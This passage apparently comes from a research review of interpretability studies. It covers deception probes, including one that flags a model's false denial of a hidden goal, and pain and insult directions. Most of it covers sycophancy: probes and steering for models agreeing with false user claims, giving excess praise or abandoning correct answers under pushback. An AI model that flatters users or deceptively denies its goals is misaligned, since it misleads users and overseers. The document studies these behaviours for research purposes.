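The new probe is better at detecting false content, but not necessarily insincerity. In the examples with conflicting instructions, it learned to label a false "No" as deceptive even though the prompt explicitly required that answer. It would probably also flag most answers in "wrong answers only". The probe could help catch misinformation, but it would not show whether the model endorses what it writes.

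The difference matters more for opinions, which may have no agreed truth value. "The congestion charge is unfair" can be a model's own judgement or a line it wrote for a character, and a probe for factual truth may not separate the two. Deception probes therefore give only indirect evidence about endorsement. A more direct test would vary a statement's truth and the model's commitment to it independently, as in this invented example.

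| | Answer to a sincere question | Line recited by an actor |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." |
| False | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." |

A probe for falsehood should separate false statements from true ones whether they are sincere or recited, and a probe for commitment should separate sincere statements from recited ones whether they are true or false. Gupta and colleagues' recital task includes only false, recited statements. If the probes also flagged true lines recited by an actor, they would be responding to recital itself. The persona test compares true and false answers, but not a sincere answer with a recital of the same words. Neither experiment can therefore show whether a model represents commitment separately.

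*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe that distinguished one model's false denial of a hidden goal from another model's identical but true denial, with an AUROC of 0.995. This is some evidence that activations contain information that isn't in the words.

### Who suffers and who receives an insult

A stance has a holder and often a recipient. Experiments on descriptions of pain have tested whether a reading depends on these roles. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 open models that separates descriptions of physical or emotional pain from descriptions of fear, anger and related states. The name refers to the content of those descriptions and leaves open whether a model feels anything. The developer of a modified Qwen model then argued that the direction only tracks pain as a topic, regardless of who is in pain.

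Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, compared a pain direction computed from first-person sentences with one computed from matched third-person sentences. The cosine between the two was 0.73 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.67 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.63 in Qwen2.5-32B. The first-person direction also separated third-person pain sentences from controls with an AUROC of at least 0.93. Much of what it captures is therefore the topic of pain, but not all of it, since first-person pain sentences scored about twice as far above controls as third-person ones.

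The direction separated first-person from third-person sentences about pain with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86. For sentences not about pain, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.63, so the change of pronoun explains only part of the separation. The transfer test alone would not have shown this.

Ferrara also quoted 20 insults and threats in three settings, where the user said them directly to the assistant, planned to say them to a coworker, or reported hearing them from a partner. To control for the wording of each setting, Ferrara compared the insults with neutral requests quoted in the same setting. At the late layers used to build the directions, insults to the assistant scored well above the neutral requests in all three models, but they scored even higher when the target was the coworker or the user.

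The order changed in other layers. Insults to the assistant scored clearly highest in 3 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and 15 of 64 in the larger one, mostly in the first half of each network. The same words can therefore produce different readings depending on whom they address, which is evidence that the readings do not reflect topic alone. But a high reading does not identify the target, and the targets can rank in opposite orders in two layers of the same model.

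The settings also differ in more than the target. The user is the aggressor in the first two and the victim in the third, and the threat to the coworker has not happened yet. Subtracting neutral requests does not remove these differences, because the neutral requests, such as planning to ask a coworker about boiled eggs, contain no threat. Changing one role at a time would show whether the readings depend on the speaker, the recipient or the danger of the situation.

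Tagliabue and colleagues ran one test closer to that design, in which they changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The average reading for this group of insults fell from 0.58 to 0.12 standard deviations, compared with −0.36 for neutral conversations, so about half of the rise above neutral remained. The words may account for that half, but a user who berates themselves may also seem to be suffering, and other people's suffering lowered the reading in these models.

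Tagliabue and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke the insults and the user was about to reply. In all 25 models, readings at the user's turn were still higher when the assistant directed insults or other harm at the user than when it described suffering. Giving the respondent an identity such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot made little difference. The readings thus seem to depend more on who is about to reply than on whether that party is the AI, much as the emotion vectors in Claude depended on who was speaking. Tagliabue and colleagues caution that a single line assigning an identity may not make a model represent itself as that character.

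In their last test, they quoted each conversation as a line between two characters in a book that the user was writing. The gap between harm directed at the listener and suffering described by the speaker shrank to 22% of its usual size, although it did not disappear in any model. The fictional frame also reduced differences among the conversations in general, but only to between 50% and 58% of their usual spread. The gap shrank at least as much on the fear, sadness and random directions, so the effect is not specific to pain. Quoting therefore changes what these models represent just before they reply, even when the quoted words stay the same.

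## Agreement with the user

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for its view. If the chatbot answers 5, it has agreed with a false claim. If the user had said 6, agreeing would have been correct. In both cases, the reply repeats the user's number. Recent experiments test whether a model's activations distinguish correct agreement from agreement with a false claim, and whether they represent agreement separately from praise.

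### Four possible replies

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) sorts replies by whether they match the user's claim and whether they are correct.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement: the user says 6 and the model says 6 | Sycophantic agreement: the user says 5 and the model says 5 |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement: the user says 5 and the model says 6 | Incorrect disagreement: the user says 6 and the model says 5 |

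A model that repeats a user's wrong claim may not know the answer. The team therefore kept only questions that the model answered reliably when no user had offered a view. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer, and the model had to give it in at least 80% of 50 samples.

The questions came from nine collections, one of arithmetic and eight of simple statements about things such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. Within each collection, the researchers varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply opened with lavish praise, so subject matter could not predict either kind of agreement.

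For each behaviour, the team took the activations at the token that ends each reply and computed the difference in means between replies that showed the behaviour and all other replies. Without steering, the model almost never agreed with a wrong claim on these questions, so the team must have supplied the sycophantic replies used to fit the directions. The activations therefore show how the model represents a false answer inserted as its reply, which may differ from what happens when it agrees with a wrong claim on its own.

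### One direction in early layers, two in later ones

In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 35. These cosines compare the main direction that the nine collections share for each behaviour, so they do not depend on arithmetic alone. On the arithmetic questions, the directions reached an AUROC of only 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 but more than 0.97 in layers 20 to 30.

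Llama-3.3-70B represents whether a reply agrees with the user's claim in much earlier layers than those where it distinguishes correct agreement from incorrect agreement. In layers 5 to 20, a classifier mistook only 38 of 20,000 agreements for disagreements, and 42 of 20,000 disagreements for agreements. But it distinguished correct from incorrect agreement with only 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. In layers 65 to 80, its accuracy on that distinction was 93%.

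Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same early overlap and later split in GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and two Llama models. In one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, they also compared the direction computed from arithmetic examples with the one computed from general facts. At the end of the reply, the two had a cosine of 0.68, and each separated its own examples almost perfectly. Two tokens earlier, the cosine was −0.12 and the directions separated their examples less well, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.56. The direction is therefore partly shared across subjects, but only at the end of the reply.

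### Steering each kind of agreement

The researchers then added the directions to running models. They measured selectivity by dividing the change in the intended behaviour by the larger of the changes in the other two, and averaged this ratio across layers.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
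| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

The ratios for agreement are weaker evidence than they look. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim and almost no wrong ones. The team steered sycophantic agreement upwards, when genuine agreement could not rise any further, and steered genuine agreement downwards, when sycophantic agreement could hardly fall any further. A single direction for "agree more" would therefore have given the same result. An average of ratios can also be dominated by a few layers in which the unintended change happened to be tiny.

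Both behaviours have more room to change on a less controlled benchmark. It takes questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and adds a user's tentative opinion, such as that a secret military base lies beneath Denver Airport. The team did not test the model's knowledge of the topics. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of 2,451 cases and with a true one in 6.2%. The table shows how steering changed these rates, in percentage points.

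| Direction and strength | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement, −32 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Sycophantic agreement, +32 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement, −32 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine agreement, +32 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Praise, −32 or +32 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Steering along the genuine-agreement direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points, so it had room to rise, but steering along the sycophantic direction hardly changed it. This is evidence against a single direction for both kinds of agreement. However, the effects are small, and the sycophantic direction's reported selectivity of 25.7 is partly due to how rare genuine agreement was. Relative to the starting rates, steering down reduced sycophantic agreement by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%.

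In SYCON-Bench, the other benchmark, a user keeps pressing a false assumption for up to five turns. The team fitted new directions on this benchmark's labelled replies. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But the two directions had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also found distinct subspaces for the two kinds of agreement. Steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement while correct agreement on hard facts stayed above 70%, although the steering direction projected about equally onto both subspaces.

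### Could truth explain the split?

Sycophantic agreement differs from genuine agreement in that the reply is false, as well as in the model's attitude to the user. A model that represented agreement and truth separately, and had no representation specific to sycophancy, might therefore produce the same results.

Suppose the first of two coordinates is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and the second is +*t* for a true answer and −*t* for a false one.

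| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | (1, *t*) | (1, −*t*) |
| Disagrees with the user | (−1, *t*) | (−1, −*t*) |

If the four kinds of reply are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives a direction proportional to (1, −*t*) for sycophantic agreement and (1, *t*) for genuine agreement. The cosine between them is (1 − *t*²)/(1 + *t*²). When *t* is small, the two directions nearly coincide, and when *t* is 1 they are perpendicular. The cosines in Qwen3-30B would require these values:

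| Layer | Reported cosine | Required *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

A truth signal that grows to about the strength of the agreement signal would therefore reproduce the split.

It would also explain the selective steering. Adding (1, −*t*) pushes the model towards agreement and towards a false answer. Both pushes make the model more likely to repeat a false claim, but they work against each other when the user's claim is true, so genuine agreement changes little. Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations and found that the other behaviours remained detectable in later layers. Two nearly perpendicular combinations of agreement and truth would give the same result.

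Truth is plausibly part of the explanation, because eight of the nine collections were adapted from statements that Marks and Tegmark had used to find truth directions. The paper's analysis rules out one simple version, in which the sycophantic direction simply detects false answers. Incorrect disagreements are also false, so they would then resemble sycophantic agreement, but in the late layers of Llama-3.3-70B the classifier mistook none of the 20,000 disagreements for agreement.

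That result does not exclude a combination of truth and agreement, because the analysis treats correct and incorrect disagreement as one class. A direct test would separate them, fitting a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using only disagreements and then applying it to agreements. If the probe ranked genuine agreement above sycophantic agreement with an AUROC near 1, the truth of the answer could explain the split between them. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the split is specific to agreement. An AUROC near 0 would suggest that the probe tracks whether the user is right, since among disagreements the user is right when the model is wrong. The paper does not fit a truth direction, and it calls the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty an open question.

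Other work supports a role for truth. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared how twelve models process false statements in isolation and false claims made by a user. In each model, 40% to 87% of the attention heads that responded most strongly in one setting also did so in the other. Within the shared heads, the directions for the two settings had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81, so they were related but not identical. In a Gemma model, a probe fitted in one setting reached an AUROC of 0.83 in the other.

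Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%. The heads seem to help the model resist false claims, and it has other ways to judge whether a claim is true. But Pandey read the activations before the model replied and compared cases where the user was wrong with cases where the user was right. The resulting direction could reflect an error in the user's claim rather than a decision to agree with it.

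A second comparison shows that a model's representation of truth does not fully explain whether it gives in to a user. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when a user doubts their correct answer. In Gemma-3-4B, the direction for giving in had an average cosine of −0.22 with a truth direction from earlier work. Steering towards truth improved both the first and second answers but barely changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Steering away from giving in reduced that rate from 40.7% to 34.4%.

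This is evidence against an account based on truth alone, but it fits one that combines truth and deference. It also concerns models giving in after pushback, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly studied single replies to a stated claim. Their results establish that models represent whether a reply agrees and whether that agreement is correct, but not that models represent sycophancy separately from those two properties.

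### Praise and agreement

A chatbot can praise users while correcting them, or agree with them without praising them. The praise direction in Qwen3-30B stayed nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions, with cosines below 0.2 throughout, and separated praise from other replies by layer 8. This early separation is unsurprising because praise in these examples is an extra sentence, such as one calling the question "truly insightful". However, the examples also included negated compliments and neutral remarks, such as calling the question "passable", so the presence of an extra remark was not enough to identify praise.

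Steering towards praise barely changed agreement, even on TruthfulQA, where the model often agreed with false claims. In the experiments on Claude described earlier, steering towards "loving" or "happy" increased sycophancy. The results may differ because warmth is broader than praise, and because the models and tests were different. A model might compliment its user more without changing its factual answers, while a general increase in warmth might change both.

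A model can use a deferential tone without changing its answer. Genadi and colleagues published a reply, generated after steering, that still included an apology and an assurance that the user was right to question the model. The reply then repeated the model's correct answer, that *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*.

The praise direction also does not show whether praise is deserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues made all the praise in their examples excessive by introducing the user as a mathematics professor and then calling them brilliant for simple subtraction. They included no examples of deserved praise, so the direction separates praise from no praise rather than sycophantic praise from genuine praise.

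A follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), scored excess praise by subtracting the praise a situation warrants from the praise a reply contains. A contribution warrants more praise when it is better than expected from that user. If a correct sum warrants 0.5 units of praise when a five-year-old does it and 0.1 when an engineer does, the same reply containing 0.6 units has an excess of 0.1 for the child and 0.5 for the engineer.

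This score agreed well with human labels (AUROC 0.919, compared with 0.700 when GPT-5.4 judged the replies directly). By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 15.1% of GPT-5.4's contained excessive praise. The rate varied greatly with the task. For Claude it was 41.9% on moral reasoning but 0.3% on chemistry. A chemistry answer can be checked, but the quality of a moral argument and the praise it deserves are more a matter of judgement. Two experienced teachers who labelled replies independently agreed only moderately on which praise was excessive. A detector of excessive praise would therefore need information about the user and their contribution, as well as a measure of praise.

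### Facts and opinions

If truth helps separate sycophantic from genuine agreement, the separation should weaken when a claim has no agreed truth value. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared sycophancy about facts and opinions. In their factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, such as one about where the Nile flows, and the user pushes back. The assistant's reply counts as sycophantic if it accepts the claim. In the opinion conversations, the assistant first takes a neutral position or disagrees with an opinion, for example about museum curation. Its reply counts as sycophantic if it then endorses the user's view.

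Another model wrote the opening exchange, and the user's pushback was one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong." The models under study wrote the final replies, so the activations came from their own answers. For each model and type of claim, the researchers collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies. They fitted probes to the activations at the end of each reply and tested them on both types of claim.

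| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The first four rows show AUROCs. The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama, and steering showed the same pattern. In Gemma, the opinion vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by up to 64 percentage points, close to the 68 points for the factual vector. In Llama, the factual vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by at most 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector.

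Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two types similarly and Llama represents them more separately. As in the study of truth probes by Ying and colleagues, a single probe could still work despite poor transfer. In Llama, a probe fitted on a mixture of both types reached 0.92 on each.

The difference in Llama may arise partly because the factual probe relies on whether the reply is false, which would not help it with opinions. In a related test on five models, Pandey found that agreement with opinions used many of the same attention heads as factual correctness but had a nearly perpendicular direction. This explanation fits Gemma-3-12B less well, because its factual probe lost little accuracy on opinions.

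A probe could also transfer between facts and opinions in Gemma by recognising stock phrases. A classifier that saw only the words of Gemma's replies reached AUROCs of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, almost matching the activation probes. For Llama, it reached 0.88 and 0.84. In the published examples from Gemma, both sycophantic replies tell the user they are right to object, and both non-sycophantic replies begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." Training the word-based classifier on one type and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer could come from wording.

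The researchers also tested whether treating facts and opinions separately helps reduce sycophancy in Llama. A single combined vector lowered the rate to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions before too many replies became unclear. Applying the factual and opinion vectors at separately chosen strengths lowered the rates to 9% and 7%. But tuning two strengths gives more settings to try than tuning one, and so more chances to find a low rate. The improvement on opinions is large enough to be interesting, though testing the chosen settings on new conversations would make it more convincing.

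### Different reasons for agreeing

People may agree with others out of kindness, to win approval or to avoid conflict. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) asked whether Gemma-2-9B represents these motives as different modes of sycophancy. They wrote a system prompt for each motive and one for a balanced, honest person, then applied all four to 948 situations involving social pressure. In one, a doctor praises a patient who has unspoken concerns about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters accept the praise without mentioning the concerns, while the balanced character raises them.

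From layer 14 onwards, linear probes identified the character perfectly. A language model judge that saw only the replies identified it 57.8% of the time from five options, one of which was an additional character who insists on accuracy. Jain and colleagues take this gap as evidence that activations contain differences that the output doesn't show. But the comparison favours the probes, because they read the activation at the end of the prompt, after the model had processed a fixed description of the character that the judge never saw. The probes may have identified the system prompt rather than a way of agreeing.

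To compare the modes, the team subtracted the balanced character's activation from each sycophantic character's activation in the same situation. The three sets of differences shared one dominant axis, and the modes differed mainly along directions with less variation. This could explain why a single steering vector can change sycophancy in general without distinguishing its forms.

Part of the shared axis may come from subtracting the same balanced character from the other three. Even if all four characters were equally distant from one another, the three differences would have cosines of 0.5 with each other. The reported alignment along the main axis is stronger than that, but the three prompts also share an instruction to adjust one's position for social reasons. The axis could represent sycophancy, a departure from the balanced character or this common wording. Checking where the character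 who insists on accuracy falls on the axis would help distinguish these possibilities.

Adding eight directions for a mode to the balanced character's activations reproduced 98% of the measured shift for approval-seeking, 86% for kindness and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing a mode's directions from its own character had little effect on the output. After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, the change was less than 7% of that from removing the whole layer. The directions therefore carry information that can influence the output, but the model does not depend on them.

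A further test removed the system prompt describing a character and instead used situations designed to invite each mode. New probes identified the mode with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, so the system prompt can't explain the result. But situations that invite flattery differ in content from those that threaten conflict, and the probes could be classifying the situation rather than the mode. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that patterns in the situation text may explain the separation.

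Transfer between the two settings is more informative. After the team removed the average difference between them, accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22, compared with about 33% for guessing among three modes. A probe that had memorised only the system prompts or the events in the situations could not have reached this accuracy. It could still have relied on themes common to both settings, such as approval in one mode and the risk of conflict in another. To separate a motive from such themes, the team would need situations that mention approval or conflict but give the character a different reason to agree.

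## When a sycophancy direction meets a stricter test

Researchers often judge a steering direction for sycophancy by how much it reduces agreement with users. A direction that made the model disagree with everything would pass that test. A stricter evaluation also checks whether the model still agrees when it should, and whether the direction predicts sycophancy on questions not used to fit it.

### Agreeing with both sides

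Buchan's *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 25 topics, with the user asserting each side in a separate conversation. Each prompt asked the model to act as a friend having a casual chat, stated the user's view and asked for a yes or no. The model answered each prompt 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The table shows how often it agreed before any steering.

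| Topic | Claim | Agreement | Opposite claim | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Cats are better than dogs | 100% | Dogs are better than cats | 95% |
| Books and films | Books are better | 90% | Films are better | 16% |
| Shape of the Earth | The Earth is flat | 0% | The Earth is round | 100% |

If the model were tested only on the first claim, it would look equally sycophantic about pets and books. Testing the opposite claim as well shows that the model has a fairly stable preference for books but goes along with whatever the user thinks about pets. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Six of the seven topics that qualified were matters of taste.

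Buchan found a steering direction by taking activations at the last token of the prompt, in layer 8 of 32, and subtracting the average for replies that agreed from the average for replies that disagreed. Adding this direction cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. It also cut agreement with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a baseline of 96%. Testing the opposite claim, that the Earth is flat, did not reveal this side effect because agreement was already at zero and could not fall.

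That baseline matches the average for five of the six correct facts. It leaves out the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted only 55% of the time. Across all six facts, the reduction was 20%.

The direction therefore suppresses agreement in general, but some kinds much more than others. The comparison is also between opinions and facts, since nearly all the sycophantic topics were opinions. Another group of seven opinion topics included remote work and vegetarianism, on which the model clearly favoured one side. Only one topic in this group counted as sycophantic, yet agreement with the first side fell by 65%. Steering probably removed some of the model's stable preferences as well as its deference.

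### Equal agreement can hide unequal confidence

Buchan argues that the baselines of 93% and 96% are too similar for one group to have fallen more simply because it started higher, and suggests that the difference arises while the model writes its reply. But agreement rates near 100% can be similar even when confidence differs greatly.

Suppose the chance of a "yes" is 93% for the claim about cats and 99.9% for the round Earth. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no", are 2.6 and 6.9. Steering that lowers both by 5 leaves −2.4 and 1.9, or chances of 8% and 87%. It nearly eliminates agreement with the first claim and only slightly reduces agreement with the second, much as in the experiment. The dinosaur statement fits this account. It was the fact the model was least sure of, and agreement with it seems to have fallen more than for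 the other facts, since including it raises the average reduction. Measuring the probability of "yes" for each claim before steering would test this explanation.

Buchan also found that the lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted how strongly steering affected that topic, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. This may be partly arithmetic, because if the model never agrees with one side, steering can reduce agreement only with the other.

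### Distinct subspaces and a shared direction

Buchan then asked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. For each kind, Buchan took the subspace defined by the ten directions along which the activations varied most. The similarity between the two subspaces was 0.153, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), compared with an average of 0.317 for random splits of the same activations. The steering direction nevertheless lay about equally in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic one and 33% in the factual one.

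One weakness in the evidence for distinct subspaces is that the real split also separates the topics by subject matter. It puts pets, drinks and seasons in one group and vaccines, evolution and the Moon landing in the other, whereas a random split mixes them. That difference alone could lower the similarity. Comparing two sets of the sycophantic topics with each other would show how large that effect is.

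The sample also has few distinct data points. The 54 factual activations come from six prompts and the 149 sycophantic ones from fourteen. The model received the same prompt on every trial of a claim, so its activations at the end of that prompt should be almost identical. Six distinct points can vary along at most five directions, so a ten-dimensional subspace fitted to the factual activations would be partly noise.

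The earlier example, with one coordinate for agreement and one for truth, suggests why the projections are equal. If all four kinds of reply are equally common, subtracting the average disagreement from the average agreement gives (2, 0). This direction has no truth component, so genuine and sycophantic agreement project onto it equally, even though a probe could easily tell them apart. Buchan describes the distinction as readable but not writable, but in the example the failure comes from the comparison that produced the direction. Subtracting genuine from sycophantic agreement would give (0, −2*t*), and Buchan did not test a direction of that kind.

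### The casual prompt

The sycophancy depended heavily on the request to act as a friend. On three of the sycophantic topics, agreement was 93% with the casual prompt that made this request, 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% with one that asked for an expert's honest assessment. A model that agrees with both a preference for cats and a preference for dogs may be playing an agreeable friend. As with the role-play used to train deception probes, it is then unclear whether the model is committed to what it says.

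The side effects of steering also varied with the prompt. At half the main steering strength, agreement with three correct facts fell by 3 points with the casual prompt, 7 with the expert prompt and 30 with the neutral one. Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects factual agreement. But each figure comes from about 30 answers to three statements, so the 30-point drop is nine answers, which might all concern the same fact.

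These results come from one small model, stored at reduced numerical precision. In Mistral-7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, a drop too small to test whether the method left correct agreement intact.

### Pushback with and without evidence

A user who objects to a model's answer may have a good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures separately how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user suggests a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers in 70.5% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 60.7%.

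Making a model less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure often made it less likely to correct wrong ones. Training this model to resist pressure on a fact-checking task cut the rate at which it abandoned correct answers by 32.9 percentage points. It also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong answers, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a note and 48.9 when the user presented it as their own view. Training on both goals together helped but did not always remove the conflict.

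Ma and colleagues also computed a direction for each change by subtracting activations without feedback from activations with it. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across four models and four collections. They conclude that the behaviours share internal mechanisms. But both directions also include the effect of adding a second user message, whether or not it contains evidence, and this would raise the cosine even if the decisions to yield and to update were unrelated.

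To separate the behaviours, the team removed from each direction the part that lay along the other. They called a steering setting selective if, under both presentations of the evidence, the model corrected more wrong answers without abandoning more correct ones. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, with the clearest gains from steering attention heads. But in Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 2 to 1, and Qwen3-8B's only selective setting improved correction by just 1.3 points. With so many settings and such a lenient criterion, some may have qualified by chance.

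### A direction that vanished on new questions

A direction can also fail before anyone uses it for steering. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions. After each answer, the user replied with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or a report that everyone else disagreed. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%.

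A language model judged which answer each reply finally settled on. Searching each reply for the correct answer instead put the capitulation rate 18 to 24 points too low, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars".

The researchers used questions on which a model gave in to some kinds of pushback and resisted others. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activation when it held firm from its average when it gave in. They then averaged these differences over questions, so a question's subject could not determine the direction. They took all activations at the last token before the second answer.

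A pilot with Qwen used 26 capitulations and 26 firm answers from 13 questions. The direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.81, and the values were between 0.7 and 0.8 in every layer. But the researchers computed these values on the same examples that defined the direction. Each example pulls its group's average slightly towards itself, so the two groups look separated even if their labels are meaningless.

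A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the activations contain no information about capitulation and vary equally along *d* independent directions. With *n*₁ examples in one group and *n*₂ in the other, the expected AUROC on the fitting examples is roughly

Φ(√(*d*(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)/2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If *d* is 20, two groups of 26 give 0.81. Qwen's full sample had 143 capitulations and 212 firm answers, which gives 0.63. The reported value was 0.62. Pure noise could therefore explain both the impressive pilot result and its decline as the sample grew.

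Aamir and Bin Adil's protocol guards against this in several steps:

1. **Hold out whole questions.** They left out one question, fitted the direction on the others, scored the omitted question's replies and repeated this for every question. Leaving out single replies would not be enough, because replies to the same question share most of their text. In the pilot, this step lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.53.
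2. **Shuffle the labels.** They randomly reassigned "gave in" and "held firm" among the replies to each question, then repeated the whole procedure. Twenty such shuffles showed what scores meaningless labels produce. A real direction had to exceed their average by at least two standard deviations.
3. **Run a positive control.** They used the same procedure to detect whether the prompt contained any pushback at all. If this had failed, a failure to find capitulation would have meant little.
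4. **Set a bar in advance.** They required an AUROC of at least 0.70 before they would try to change the model's behaviour with the direction.

The table shows the results from the full samples.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples used for fitting | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
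| Positive control, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Llama's direction did no better than shuffled labels. Qwen's barely passed the threshold set by the shuffled scores, and even that result is doubtful. Qwen's score is the best of 28 layers, while the shuffled scores averaged 0.504, which suggests that the threshold did not account for choosing the best layer.

The type of pushback could also account for it. In Qwen, plain doubt was the most effective, changing 50% of correct answers (the emotional appeal changed 38%). In Llama, the emotional appeal was the most effective, changing 52% (plain doubt changed 38%). A classifier given only the type of pushback Qwen received would score about 0.56, based on the published counts. Shuffling breaks the link between wording and outcome, so it does not control for the effect of wording.

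The positive control was very easy because only one set of prompts contained an extra message. It shows that the procedure can find a large difference, but not how well it finds a subtle one. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have comfortably passed the shuffled-label threshold. The perfect control score also shows how easily a second message could contribute to the directions that Ma and colleagues compared.

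The null result applies only to a single linear direction, measured before the answer, in two very small models. These models may still represent capitulation in some other way. The researchers did not test steering because neither direction met the threshold they had set.

### Steering a few attention heads

The residual stream may be the wrong place to intervene. Genadi and colleagues fitted probes for capitulation in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their best residual-stream probe in Gemma was 99.6% accurate, but steering along residual-stream directions barely changed the model's capitulation rate, which went from 40.7% to 41.2%. Steering the attention heads with the most accurate probes lowered it to 34.4%. In Llama, steering heads lowered the rate from 51.7% to 25.0%, while steering the residual stream lowered it to 44.2%.

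Some of Llama's improvement was not specific to sycophancy, since random directions in the attention heads lowered its rate to 42.7%. In Gemma, random directions raised the rate to 45.1%. A system prompt asking the model to stay truthful lowered Llama's rate to 37.5% but had no effect on Gemma's.

The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, so readers can reconstruct approximate counts. Some of the models' first answers were wrong, so the percentages also show whether steering made the models less likely to correct a mistake when the user expressed doubt.

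| | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unsteered | 35 of 86 | 19 of 78 |
| Gemma, heads steered | 31 of 90 | 29 of 74 |
| Llama, unsteered | 44 of 85 | 20 of 79 |
| Llama, heads steered | 21 of 84 | 18 of 80 |

Gemma abandoned only four fewer answers when steered, which could easily be chance. Llama's capitulation rate fell much more, and its rate of correction hardly changed. This is encouraging evidence of selectivity, but the user offered only doubt, so the test doesn't show whether a model with steered heads would still respond to evidence.

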